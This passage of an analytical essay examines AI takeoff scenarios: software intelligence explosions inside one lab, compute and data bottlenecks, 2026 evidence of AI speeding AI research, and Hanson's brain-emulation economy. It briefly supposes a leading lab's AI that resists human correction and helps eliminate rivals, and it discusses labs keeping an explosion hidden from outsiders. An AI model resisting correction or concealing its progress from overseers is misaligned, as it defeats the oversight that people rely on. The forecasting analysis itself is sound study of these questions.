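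Speed is only one factor on his list, which also includes how easily ideas spread, whether governments regulate the winner or take its gains, and how easily a project can stay ahead once its lead is large enough. Christiano doubts that there will be a single winner. He agrees that very fast changes in capability would probably produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but he doubts that the changes will be so abrupt.

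Grace raises a different problem in the comments to her guide. Before the crossover, most of the improvement in the leader's AI comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar rate. The leader would then pull away only after the crossover, if at all.

Martin and Eth deny that speed has any direct effect on whether many projects end up with comparable AI. Even in an intelligence explosion, they write, progress "could accelerate uniformly", so that no project gets a chance to pull ahead. They list other causes, some of which have little to do with speed. If most of the cost of advanced AI is a fixed cost, such as an enormous training run, few projects can afford to compete. If AI improves a great deal when it runs on more hardware, leaders can spend their profits on chips and increase their lead. But if AI systems can easily trade pieces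 of code or knowledge, the leader's advances soon reach everyone else.

Their remaining causes do change with speed:

- **Imitation.** Laggards can catch up if copying a successful project is easier than making discoveries. In a fast takeoff the leader may move away more quickly than they can copy.
- **Secrecy.** Projects that keep their advances to themselves stay ahead for longer. If AI that improves AI pays off very quickly, a project may gain more from using an advance at home than from selling it.
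- **Removal of laggards.** A leader may eliminate its rivals or absorb them. Martin and Eth consider this more likely if the projects are racing, and also if the leader's AI resists human correction and is less restrained about whom it harms.

Martin and Eth conclude that a faster takeoff makes it less likely that many projects share the result, though how much less is highly uncertain. The effect depends on whether everything speeds up together or AI speeds up while the rest of society stays much as it is. If laws, companies and human habits change at the old pace, the leader's rivals have little chance to respond. Comparing this with Bostrom requires care, because Martin and Eth define the speed of a takeoff by how fast the economy grows once the technology has matured, not by how many months the takeoff lasts.

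### A four-month lead in numbers

Both arguments begin with a small lead and disagree about what an acceleration does to it. The size of the gap follows from a short formula:

gap = 10^(lead in years × tenfold increases per year)

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a four-month lead gives the leader 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times as much as its rival. If growth speeds up to ten tenfold increases a year and the lead is still four months, the exponent is ten times larger and the leader has 10^(10/3), or about 2,150, times as much.

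If each project has to build the AI that accelerates its own research, the follower speeds up four months after the leader, and the lead stays at four months. During those months the leader's effective compute grows at the new pace and the follower's at the old one, so the gap between them widens. If both projects instead speed up on the same day, the gap stays at 2.2 times, but the follower can cover it in a tenth of the time, so the lead shrinks from four months to about 12 days.

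Most real cases would lie in between. The table shows the gap once both projects are growing at the new pace, for different delays between the leader's speedup and the follower's.

| Follower's delay | Gap in effective compute | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 times | 12 days |
| 1 month | 12 times | 40 days |
| 2 months | 68 times | 67 days |
| 3 months | 380 times | 94 days |
| 4 months | 2,150 times | 4 months |

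Suppose again that being far ahead means having at least a hundred times a rival's effective compute. The follower then avoids falling far behind if it speeds up within about ten weeks of the leader. Ten weeks is short, but it doesn't seem unusual for a method to leak or for a company to start selling a new system in that time. If the leader sells access to AI that does research, its customers may include its rivals, which would then speed up at nearly the same time as the leader.

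The length of the takeoff matters too. If superintelligence requires only a thousandfold increase from the point where the leader speeds up, the leader gets there in 3.6 months. A follower four months behind will not have begun to accelerate by then, which is Bostrom's case. But if progress then reaches a ceiling, the follower reaches the same level four months after the leader, so the leader has four months to make its advantage permanent.

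A rival that expects to fall this far behind might act first. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on a forecasting scenario, Scott Alexander imagines the United States on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. A three-month lead amounts to a 1.8-fold advantage in effective compute at the old pace of progress, but more than a 300-fold advantage at the accelerated pace. He writes that if everybody sees this coming, the side that is behind has a strong incentive to do something dramatic, perhaps to attack American data centres. States also have quieter options, such as sabotaging a training run.

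Such reactions threaten a slow and local takeoff most, because rivals have years to notice the lead, copy the leader, form a coalition or use force. A lead can last that long only if something keeps renewing it. High fixed costs could do this, and so could profits that the leader spends on more chips. A state could also bring most of the world's research effort into one programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which Martin and Eth treat as a route to concentrated AI separate from their list of causes. All of these explanations are possible, but slowness and locality fit together poorly because each explanation needs its own evidence.

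A fast takeoff, by contrast, can be either local or global. It will be local if rivals speed up late and global if they speed up early. Without knowing how the accelerating technology spreads, there is no good reason to treat either as the normal case.

### What the check leaves standing

| Pair of answers | Mark | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth and fast | Free | Small steps can follow one another more and more quickly |
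| Smooth and slow | Free | Technologies usually develop this way |
| Jumpy and fast | Free | The jump covers much of the distance at once |
| Jumpy and slow | Free | The jump must end well short of the finish |
| Smooth and local | Strained | Needs a fast takeoff, or a leader that grows faster for years |
| Smooth and global | Free | No single advance puts anyone far ahead |
| Jumpy and local | Free | Somebody finds the jump first |
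| Jumpy and global | Strained | The method must spread before the takeoff ends |
| Fast and local | Free | Rivals speed up too late |
| Fast and global | Free | Rivals speed up at almost the same time |
| Slow and local | Strained | Something must keep renewing the lead |
| Slow and global | Free | Rivals have years to catch up |

Every pair of answers is compatible, so logic alone rules out none of the eight combinations. It does rule out particular versions of them, such as a slow takeoff in which one jump covers the entire distance. Most morphological models exclude far more. Ritchey reports that between 1 and 10 percent of the combinations usually survive. He also finds that models of the distant future often keep nearly all of their combinations, because developments so far ahead are hard to rule out with confidence.

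Three answers can be compatible in pairs and still fit badly together, so each combination also needs to be checked as a whole, to see how the third answer affects a pair that fits poorly. Smooth and local are such a pair, but they fit together better when takeoff is fast, because even a lead of a few months can then grow into an enormous gap. Similarly, a slow takeoff helps a jump become global by giving the method time to spread.

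In other combinations, the third answer adds a difficulty. If a takeoff is jumpy, fast and global, the new method has to reach everyone within months or even weeks. That could happen if the method were published, or if several projects were already close to the same breakthrough. In a jumpy, slow and local takeoff, the jump gives one project a head start, but some barrier has to preserve that lead for years. A smooth, slow and local takeoff has two strained pairs and neither a jump nor a burst of speed to create the gap, so anyone who proposes it has to explain how one project got far ahead and why the others never caught up.

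## Smooth, fast and local: a software explosion inside one laboratory

A small lead can become a large one without any sudden jump if progress accelerates enough. The best-developed mechanism for this is the software explosion, in which AI improves the software behind AI and progress speeds up sharply while the stock of chips stays about the same. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes it as two repeating steps. AI systems that are good at AI research enlarge a laboratory's effective research workforce, and that workforce then builds better AI systems.

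### Three feedback loops

AI could also improve the chips it runs on. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the software loop, AI takes over the work of a laboratory's researchers and finds better training algorithms, better artificial training data and better ways of using a finished model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds machines that TSMC needs. Existing factories then make more powerful chips. In the chip production loop, robots extract the raw materials and build and run more chip factories.

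The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough. Room for growth is the factor by which a loop could multiply effective compute before it reaches physical limits.

| Loop | Longest usual delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth | Who controls an explosion that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms |
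| Chip technology | Many months, to refit factories and print chips | 65% | 10⁶ | The same owners, with indirect influence from the semiconductor supply chain |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | 80% | 10⁵, or 10¹⁴ with all the sun's energy | All of these, plus much of the industrial base, such as mining, construction and energy |

The software loop would probably start first, followed by chip research and then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and laboratories can record their own staff at work to produce training data. Chip research is harder to automate because its experiments are physical and much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other companies. Chip production needs advanced robots, which have been slow to develop.

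Each later loop adds to the earlier ones, so there are three kinds of explosion. A software explosion uses only the first loop. An AI-technology explosion, as Forethought calls it, adds chip technology, which raises the chance of acceleration to about 75 percent and the room for growth to a factor of 10¹⁸. A full-stack explosion uses all three loops, with about a 90 percent chance of acceleration and room to grow by a factor of 10²³ on Earth's energy alone. These probabilities don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the real chances are lower.

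The room for software growth is especially uncertain. The estimate is based on the assumption that the first AI at the level of top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train. A person learns with about 10²⁴, so software could become 100,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. The remaining factor of ten million is a guess at how much more efficient than the brain software could become. If capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have recently, the full 10¹²-fold gain would produce roughly four advances as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

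Forethought combines the loops into three scenarios. In the gradual scenario, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration, so it has to wait for a full-stack explosion, which starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast. In the bumpy scenario, a rapid software explosion multiplies effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows down, and chips and factories later drive a second acceleration. In the rapid scenario, software alone multiplies effective compute at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI then shortens the delays in making chips, so the other loops take over before anyone notices a slowdown.

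The gradual scenario is too slow for this combination and would involve too many participants. A laboratory that wants better chips depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that wants many more factories also needs mines, building firms and power stations. China and the Gulf states might play a large part, because they can expand industry quickly. Any of these participants could refuse to cooperate or demand a share of the results.

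The software loop, by contrast, replaces only the laboratory's own researchers and runs on chips the laboratory already has. Nobody outside has to take part, or even know about it. Forethought thinks a software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI chips are, and that power could end up with a single company if the explosion is large enough for the front-runner to pull far ahead.

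### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Automating research speeds it up once, but the pace may then fall again. Better software gives a laboratory more research labour, but each further improvement is harder to find. Forethought measures the balance between these effects with a number usually called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research (all the relevant research done so far) doubles once.

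If one doubling of cumulative research yields r doublings of software, then one doubling of software requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each software doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much AI research per month. So the time needed changes by this factor:

length of a doubling / length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

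If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, progress is exponential, and if it is less than 1, the initial burst fades.

Forethought uses a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from work by Davidson and Tom Houlden. They started from estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Those estimates range from 0.8 to 3.5 across several kinds of AI software, and Davidson and Houlden adjusted them for types of progress that efficiency doesn't capture. The table shows what different values would mean if the first doubling took one month, about ten times the current pace. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and forty use up the whole 10¹².

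| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings | Forty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | About 1,500 years | Longer than the age of the universe |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 months | About 450 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6 months | 9 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |

At r = 1.2, the last thirty doublings fit into three months. Near the end, the formula gives doubling times below one day, a limit that Forethought considers conceivable. Making every doubling take at least a day adds less than a week to the total. The starting pace matters more, since every duration in the table is twice as long if the first doubling takes two months.

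The range for r includes values above and below 1, so the evidence is compatible with an explosion that takes a few months and with no explosion at all. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from historical data that feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. But r should fall as software approaches its limits, and it could fall much earlier if researchers run out of a particular kind of improvement.

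The derivation also treats better software as equivalent to more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to standard models of this kind because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It proposes a model that separates efficiency (research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). A laboratory could have a million copies of an AI that writes excellent code and still make slow progress if the AI is bad at choosing what to test.

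### Three months to train a model

Some improvements, such as better prompts or a more efficient way of running a finished model, help the AI workforce immediately. A better training algorithm helps only after somebody has used it to train a new model, which takes about three months.

Suppose every improvement requires a new model, and the laboratory starts a training run every three months, each using the software known when it begins. At r = 1.2 and with the same starting pace, the AI workforce doesn't improve for the first six months. Ten doublings take about 18 months, compared with six months without the delay, and forty take about four years. The takeoff is fast if ten doublings are enough to get far beyond human ability, but slow if forty are needed.

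Training runs could also get shorter. A laboratory that makes training twice as efficient can use the gain to train an equally capable model in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this to estimate how much retraining would slow the acceleration. Software has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast if no retraining is needed, and six times if it is, because the laboratory uses one doubling to shorten its training runs. Progress still accelerates, but takes about 20 percent longer to do so.

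In a more extreme case, where one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two doublings. Retraining therefore slows the most dramatic explosions the most.

Forethought's simulation gives a longer delay. It begins with human-level AI that took 100 days to train, then divides compute equally between research and continual training. Under one set of assumptions, the explosion takes five months without retraining and 16 months with it. If the first model took 30 days to train, the explosion takes ten months with retraining. The simulated explosion ends when capabilities become infinite, so a real one would reach some limit earlier.

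The simulation assumes that training still takes 100 days when software research is running ten times as fast as today. The 20 percent estimate assumes that laboratories have shortened their training runs along the way. They would have time to shorten them if full automation came gradually, but an unexpected breakthrough would leave them with 100-day runs. This is another reason, besides those Raymond Arnold gives, to expect smooth takeoffs to finish sooner.

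### What people outside would notice

This takeoff is smooth inside the laboratory. Even if every training run takes three months, each model is only about two to twenty times as efficient as the one before. If effective compute grows tenfold in a normal year, the largest step equals little more than a year of progress.

Outsiders see only the systems that the laboratory releases. Forty doublings equal about twelve years of normal progress. If they happen within nine months and the laboratory releases nothing in that time, its next product will be about 11 years ahead of the normal trend, which counts as a jump by AI Impacts' ten-year test. If they take four years, the same product will be only eight years ahead and won't count as a jump. Whether outsiders see a jump therefore depends on both the laboratory's secrecy and how long the explosion takes.

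They would have few other signs to go by, because the laboratory doesn't need to order chips, build data centres or change its existing products. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also consider an acceleration limited to narrow capabilities useful for improving algorithms. AI may get better at these first because a computer can quickly check whether a change made a program faster. Broader abilities that matter to most of the economy could improve much more slowly. A government that relied on economic statistics would then miss the explosion, which is one reason *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* makes visibility into automated AI research its first priority.

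### Experiments need chips

The formula for r assumes that doubling AI labour doubles the amount of research done. But AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and the number of chips stays roughly fixed during a software explosion. Laboratories already use most of their research compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs.

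How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ), which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. If σ is high, AI researchers can compensate for a shortage of chips by thinking harder, perhaps by finding the flaws in an experiment before running it or by learning the same thing from a smaller one. If σ is zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so adding AI researchers without adding chips doesn't speed it up.

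Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from data on AI laboratories in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so a software explosion could plausibly go ahead. In their alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, σ is about zero. Their data were limited, especially on wages and research compute, and Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

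At r = 1.2, ten doublings take six months if research speeds up in step with software. If the shortage of chips keeps research at its starting speed, each doubling takes 1.78 times as long as the last, so ten take 34 years.

The pessimistic calculation probably goes too far. More efficient software reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so the same chips can run more experiments on models of that ability. Experiments at the frontier also can't keep growing if the largest training runs stay the same size. And if the world's stock of chips kept growing at the recent rate of about 3.3 times a year, it would increase about sixfold over 18 months, although a single laboratory might not get its share. Eth and Davidson concluded that possible workarounds for experiments that need a lot of compute could still allow a runaway feedback loop.

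Another version of the objection may be harder to answer. Many improvements in algorithms help more when laboratories train larger models, so some past software progress may have depended on growing training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further does not increase capability until the laboratory gets more compute.

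Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that this could very plausibly block a software explosion. If algorithms improve only half as fast when training compute stays constant, r is half as large as the historical record suggests. The central estimate would drop from 1.2 to 0.6, and ten doublings would take 14 years. One possible reply is that laboratories looked for methods that suit larger computers because their computers were getting larger. With fixed compute they would have a reason to look for different methods, though nobody knows how many exist.

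Forethought is much less worried about data. Software progress partly consists of learning more from the same data, and researchers can reuse a dataset in many experiments. Forethought still expects data to slow progress in two ways. Once AI is better than human experts, laboratories can no longer improve their training data by paying experts to demonstrate their work. AI may also struggle with the techniques it invents, because it learned about existing ones from millions of human-written explanations and programs, and no such material exists for new ones.

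Forethought argues that both problems make every stage harder by roughly the same proportion. If each doubling takes 50 percent longer, ten doublings at r = 1.2 take about nine months instead of six, but later doublings are still shorter than earlier ones. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

This argument doesn't cover the period before the explosion. There is plenty of data on programming but much less on how good researchers decide which ideas to pursue. Forethought thinks a lack of data on those decisions could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

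### Rivals, theft and customers

If a software explosion is possible, several laboratories might have one. The laboratory that starts with the most chips and the best algorithms can go faster, and its lead in capability can grow much larger than its initial advantage. Suppose two laboratories automate their research on the same day with equally good software, but one has half as many chips. At r = 1.2, the larger one completes ten doublings in just over six months. By then the smaller one has completed fewer than four, and the larger one's software is about 80 times as efficient. If the two had equal numbers of chips, the result would depend mainly on how much later the second one sped up, as in the earlier example of a four-month lead.

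Leaks and theft would narrow the gap. Algorithms are ideas that an employee can take to another company, and a finished model is a file that somebody can copy. Suppose the smaller laboratory in the example steals the leader's model and methods after the leader's fifth doubling. When the leader finishes its tenth, its software is about seven times as efficient as the thief's, instead of 80 times. The thief has fewer chips, so it immediately starts falling behind again and has to steal again to keep up.

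Full automation would reduce this risk in one way, because fewer people would understand the latest methods and be able to pass them on. But each stolen model would be more useful to a rival, because it would contain more progress and could also work as an AI researcher, helping the rival to rediscover methods it hadn't stolen. A laboratory that can't protect its models from a determined state therefore can't count on a local takeoff, however fast its own research becomes.

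A laboratory that keeps its best system to itself, so that rivals can't buy it for their own research, loses revenue that could pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues' model includes an economic loop in which better AI brings in more money, which buys the compute and data that produce better AI. Revenue at AI companies has recently grown about threefold a year.

A laboratory can more easily afford secrecy if the explosion is short. Outside investment pays for much of what laboratories spend, so a company with large reserves might manage for six months without revenue from its newest system. It could also move chips from products to research, which would double its research compute if products had been using half of the chips. Over several years, however, a laboratory that sells nothing would probably be outbid for chips by competitors that do sell, so the need for revenue is a stronger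 objection to a long explosion than to a short one.

### How strong the feedback was in 2026

AI already contributes to AI research, but this alone doesn't mean that an explosion has begun. Cunningham and colleagues look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour or training compute. In a simplified form, their condition is:

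return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to software > 1

The first factor is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and it plays the same role as r. They take both to grow about threefold a year, so this factor is 1. For the other two factors, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The last factor is about 6.5, because multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) has raised the score by about 6.5 points. The condition therefore holds if each additional point increases research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

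They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point, while 15 percent per point would have required about a ninefold increase.

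The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and it measures people's productivity rather than total research effort, which also depends on compute. If the true increase was only twofold, the 9 percent estimate drops to between 4 and 5 percent per point. The threshold is also uncertain, because the threefold annual growth in software efficiency comes from a 2024 study of one stage of training. A 2026 estimate by Epoch AI's Anson Ho, which covers all stages, is tenfold. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to roughly 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent estimate. So the calculation suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough, but using a different published estimate for one input can reverse that result.

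The calculation also describes an average over more than a year, and the feedback seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues collect several signs of this:

- Citing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Claude models released in 2025 had won half the time.
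- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

A newer chart from OpenAI shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and about $600 in late August. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), who discussed the chart in September, guesses that the last increase began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. But lines of code and spending on agents mostly measure how much researchers use AI. They could rise a hundredfold while the rate of useful discoveries rises much less.

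AI models have done less well in tests of discovery itself. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to the news site The Decoder, contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements, and each percentage point took roughly 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models the record version from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 on improving it, but they made only small contributions.

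*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. An agent may find many improvements quickly and then run out of those it can reach. The burst of progress would then end before a software explosion could develop.

A burst can also end because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two steps, each using 50 units of compute, and AI finds better algorithms only for the second. Even if that step no longer needs any compute, the total drops from 100 to 50, so training becomes at most twice as efficient. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the first step too. In a METR (2026) research note, two of the economists who worked on the threshold calculation say the evidence for such bottlenecks isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

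Laboratories could reduce much of this uncertainty with data they already have or could collect. They publish almost nothing on how much compute they use to run AI researchers, although this figure is needed to estimate how much research effort increases as AI improves. A more direct test would be to give similar research teams different generations of a model and compare their results. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by the original calculation Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

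## Fast and global: an economy of brain emulations, and other shared accelerations

Robin Hanson's scenario multiplies workers of every kind, rather than just the AI researchers inside one laboratory, as a software explosion does. Many firms hire these workers, so the whole economy accelerates. The workers are brain emulations, or "ems". To make an em, engineers scan a human brain and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. The em has the memories, skills and habits of the original person. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that ems are cheap to make and works out the consequences using standard economics and other sciences.

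An em is no cleverer than the person it came from, but ems can be numerous and fast. The book's chapter *Variations* puts their usual speed within a factor of four of a thousand times human speed. At a thousand times human speed, an em does a thousand years of work in one year. A large population of such ems would together far exceed human ability, and in that sense the scenario is an AI takeoff.

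### Workers that factories can build

An employer can train one em for a job and then make a million trained copies. Employers keep adding copies as long as each one earns more than its computer costs, so competition pushes wages down. Hanson expects this to happen early, with almost all wages within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware rental and utilities by the time a thousand people's ems compete for jobs and developers have found a thousand useful small changes to em minds.

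An equation in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* ties the wage to computer prices:

yearly earnings of a machine worker = (interest rate + yearly fall in computer prices) × price of its computer

The computer's owner has to earn enough to cover interest and the computer's loss of value. With interest at 5 percent and prices that halve every two years, a $10,000 computer must earn about $4,000 a year. A year later, an equally good computer costs about $7,100 and has to earn $2,800. Wages therefore halve every two years along with hardware prices, and people can't live on them for long. Humans could still become richer if they keep a constant share of the world's capital.

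Hanson notes that near-subsistence wages were normal for almost all humans until a few hundred years ago. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), replies that this would not console a parent whose child was going to earn such a wage. Governments might well restrict copying for the same reason, but Hanson thinks restrictions would need strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance.

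Copying also changes growth, as a small invented economy shows. Count everything in machines, and suppose that owners reinvest all the output:

output per year = 0.2 × √(machines × workers)

With 100 machines and 100 workers, the economy produces 20 machines a year. If the number of workers can't grow, doubling the machines raises output by only 41 percent, and doubling output takes four times as many machines. Each doubling of output takes twice as long as the last. If owners can buy emulated workers too, they expand both together, and output grows in proportion. The cheaper a worker's computer is, the faster output grows.

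| Cost of a worker's computer | Workers per machine | Time for output to double | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying possible | 1 at first, then fewer | 10 years, then 20, then 40 | Rises from 1/10 of a machine |
| 1 machine | 1 | 7 years | 1/10 of a machine |
| 1/100 of a machine | 100 | 8 months | 1/100 of a machine |
| 1/10,000 of a machine | 10,000 | 25 days | 1/1,000 of a machine |

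The example leaves out land, energy and the time it takes to build a factory, so its last row shows only that a doubling time of weeks is compatible with the economics of copying. Hanson estimates a doubling time of a few weeks, based partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass and partly on historical growth rates. He thinks the speed of em minds contributes little.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates in more detail how fast physical capital can reproduce itself once machines do all the work. It uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry needs from all the others. With present production methods, the economy doubles in about a year. Allowing for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and methods that use more labour shortens this to four to eight months, which would make the economy between eight and 64 times as large after two years. This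 doubling time is longer than Hanson's estimate of weeks but shorter than the 18 months from his conservative growth equation. The estimate of months seems better supported than the estimate of weeks because the tables cover whole supply chains.

### A fourth era of growth

In *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), Hanson divides the past into three eras of foraging, farming and industry. He writes that the economy grew at a steady pace within each era, then switched to a pace more than a hundred times faster in less time than it had previously taken to double. A hundredfold speedup would cut today's doubling time of about 15 years to less than two months. Hanson expects the transition from the present pace to doubling every month or faster to take less than a decade. Since each era has been shorter than the one before, the new one might last only a year or two.

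Three eras contain only two changes of pace, which is very little to extrapolate from. A forecast based on this pattern has also failed: in 1998 Hanson's median date for a change to a doubling time of one or two years was around 2025, but the world economy still grows by a few percent a year. Because he attached large uncertainties to the date, the miss is stronger evidence against his timing than against the pattern.

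In an economy that doubles monthly, one month brings as much growth as 15 years of the industrial era, which exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a jump. But the same month may not be a jump if the earlier trend is the hyperbola that fits the last 10,000 years of world output. Both comparisons concern output, and whether AI capability jumps depends instead on how the first ems arrive.

### Which technology is ready last

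Making an em takes a scanner that can record a whole brain in enough detail, a way to turn the scan into a working model, and enough computing power to run it. Hanson told Horgan in an interview, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers need to understand how each type of cell processes signals but not why the brain works at higher levels of organisation. This is still demanding, because the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* defines a biologically faithful emulation as one with a wiring diagram of every neuron, a detailed model of the neurons' electrical activity, and the brain's various cell types and chemical signals.

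Hanson's scenario can arrive smoothly or suddenly, depending on which of its three requirements is ready last. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random futures to find out. Each has a required level of detail, a computing budget of $1 million to $1 billion, a path for computer prices, and dates on which scanning and neuroscience succeed. In the model, if emulation ever arrives, it has an even chance of arriving before 2064.

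Computing comes last in 56 percent of the cases. Researchers can then emulate small animals first, and everybody can see that human ems only need cheaper computers. The first human em may need a billion-dollar machine, but Sandberg thinks an em has to cost roughly a million dollars to compete with human workers. If computer prices halve every two years, the cost takes 20 years to fall that far.

Neuroscience comes last in 35 percent of the cases. The breakthrough may then follow a long period without visible progress, when few people are still watching the field. Scanning comes last in 8 percent, and firms may then have to run many ems from the few brains they have scanned.

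Sandberg also estimates how many ems a million dollars can run when the first one works. If computing is the last technology to be ready, the number is at most one. If scanning or neuroscience is last, the number is typically below a thousand, but in some futures it reaches billions or far more because computers keep improving while the other work lags. He likens the most extreme cases to a scenario he and Carl Shulman discussed in 2010, and says it is unclear how plausible these cases are.

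Martin and Eth explain in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* that spare computers alone do not produce a jump, since AI that approaches human level gradually can use up the overhang on the way. But if something else makes its abilities jump, the overhang makes the jump much larger. They think emulation could cause such a jump, because a project that is 99 percent of the way to an em probably has far less than 99 percent of an em's abilities. A model with every connection right but the wrong signal strengths might do nothing useful.

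The same paper lists Hanson among those who expect no discontinuity, which seems to contradict this. Scoring ability and cost separately resolves the conflict. On the day an em first works, the share of mental jobs that emulation can do goes from almost none to almost all. In the smooth version of Hanson's scenario, that em needs a billion-dollar computer, so no employer will hire it and the cost of skilled work doesn't change. Years later, the price of an em falls gradually below the human wage. In the jumpy version, computers are already plentiful when the last technology needed for emulation is ready, so the jump in ability brings a sudden drop in the cost of skilled work.

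Which version is more likely depends on inputs that nobody knows well. When Sandberg uses a different set of historical computer prices, computing is the last technology to be ready in only 32 percent of cases, and neuroscience is last in 51 percent. He describes the other inputs as his own guesses. A more recent memo, *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, divides the problem into scanning and "functionalization", or turning the scan into something that works like a brain. If those two turn out to be the slow parts, the discontinuous version is the one to plan for.

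The smooth version also might not count as fast. It could take decades from the first working em, and it can fit within two years only if we start counting when ems become cheaper than people.

### Renting ems out or keeping them at home

Hanson's growth equation describes a single economy with competitive wages and no separate firms. It therefore assumes that many actors share the acceleration, and is not evidence that they would. The first owner of ems might behave very differently from a competitive market.

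The production rule from the invented economy shows why the owner might trade. Suppose the rest of the world has 10,000 machines and 10,000 workers, while the owner has one machine and 10,000 ems. If all the ems share that one machine, they produce 20 machines a year. If the owner rents them out at the going wage, world output rises from 2,000 machines a year to about 2,830, and the owner receives about 710 of those. That is about 35 times what the ems would produce alone, because they need equipment that other people own. Specialisation is another reason to trade, since a firm that didn't trade would have to make its own steel, chips and electricity.

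But the owner in this example also ends up with a quarter of the world's income, so trade keeps others involved but doesn't keep them level with the owner. That would require several sellers, whose competition drives the price of em labour down to the cost of hardware. Hanson expects several, because he thinks dozens of groups will try once a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. He also finds it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

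Carl Shulman, arguing against Hanson, pointed out that the first owner could put its ems to work on improving ems. Once an em engineer costs less than a human one, the project no longer depends on hiring people. If 5,000 people built the first em and the project can get enough computers for five million copies, its research staff grows a thousandfold. Better em software then lets the same computers run more copies, which is the software loop again. The copies all begin with the same loyalties, so they may keep secrets better than a human staff. Shulman also thinks a government would probably take over any firm that got this far, and the government could give the project a large part of the country's server farms.

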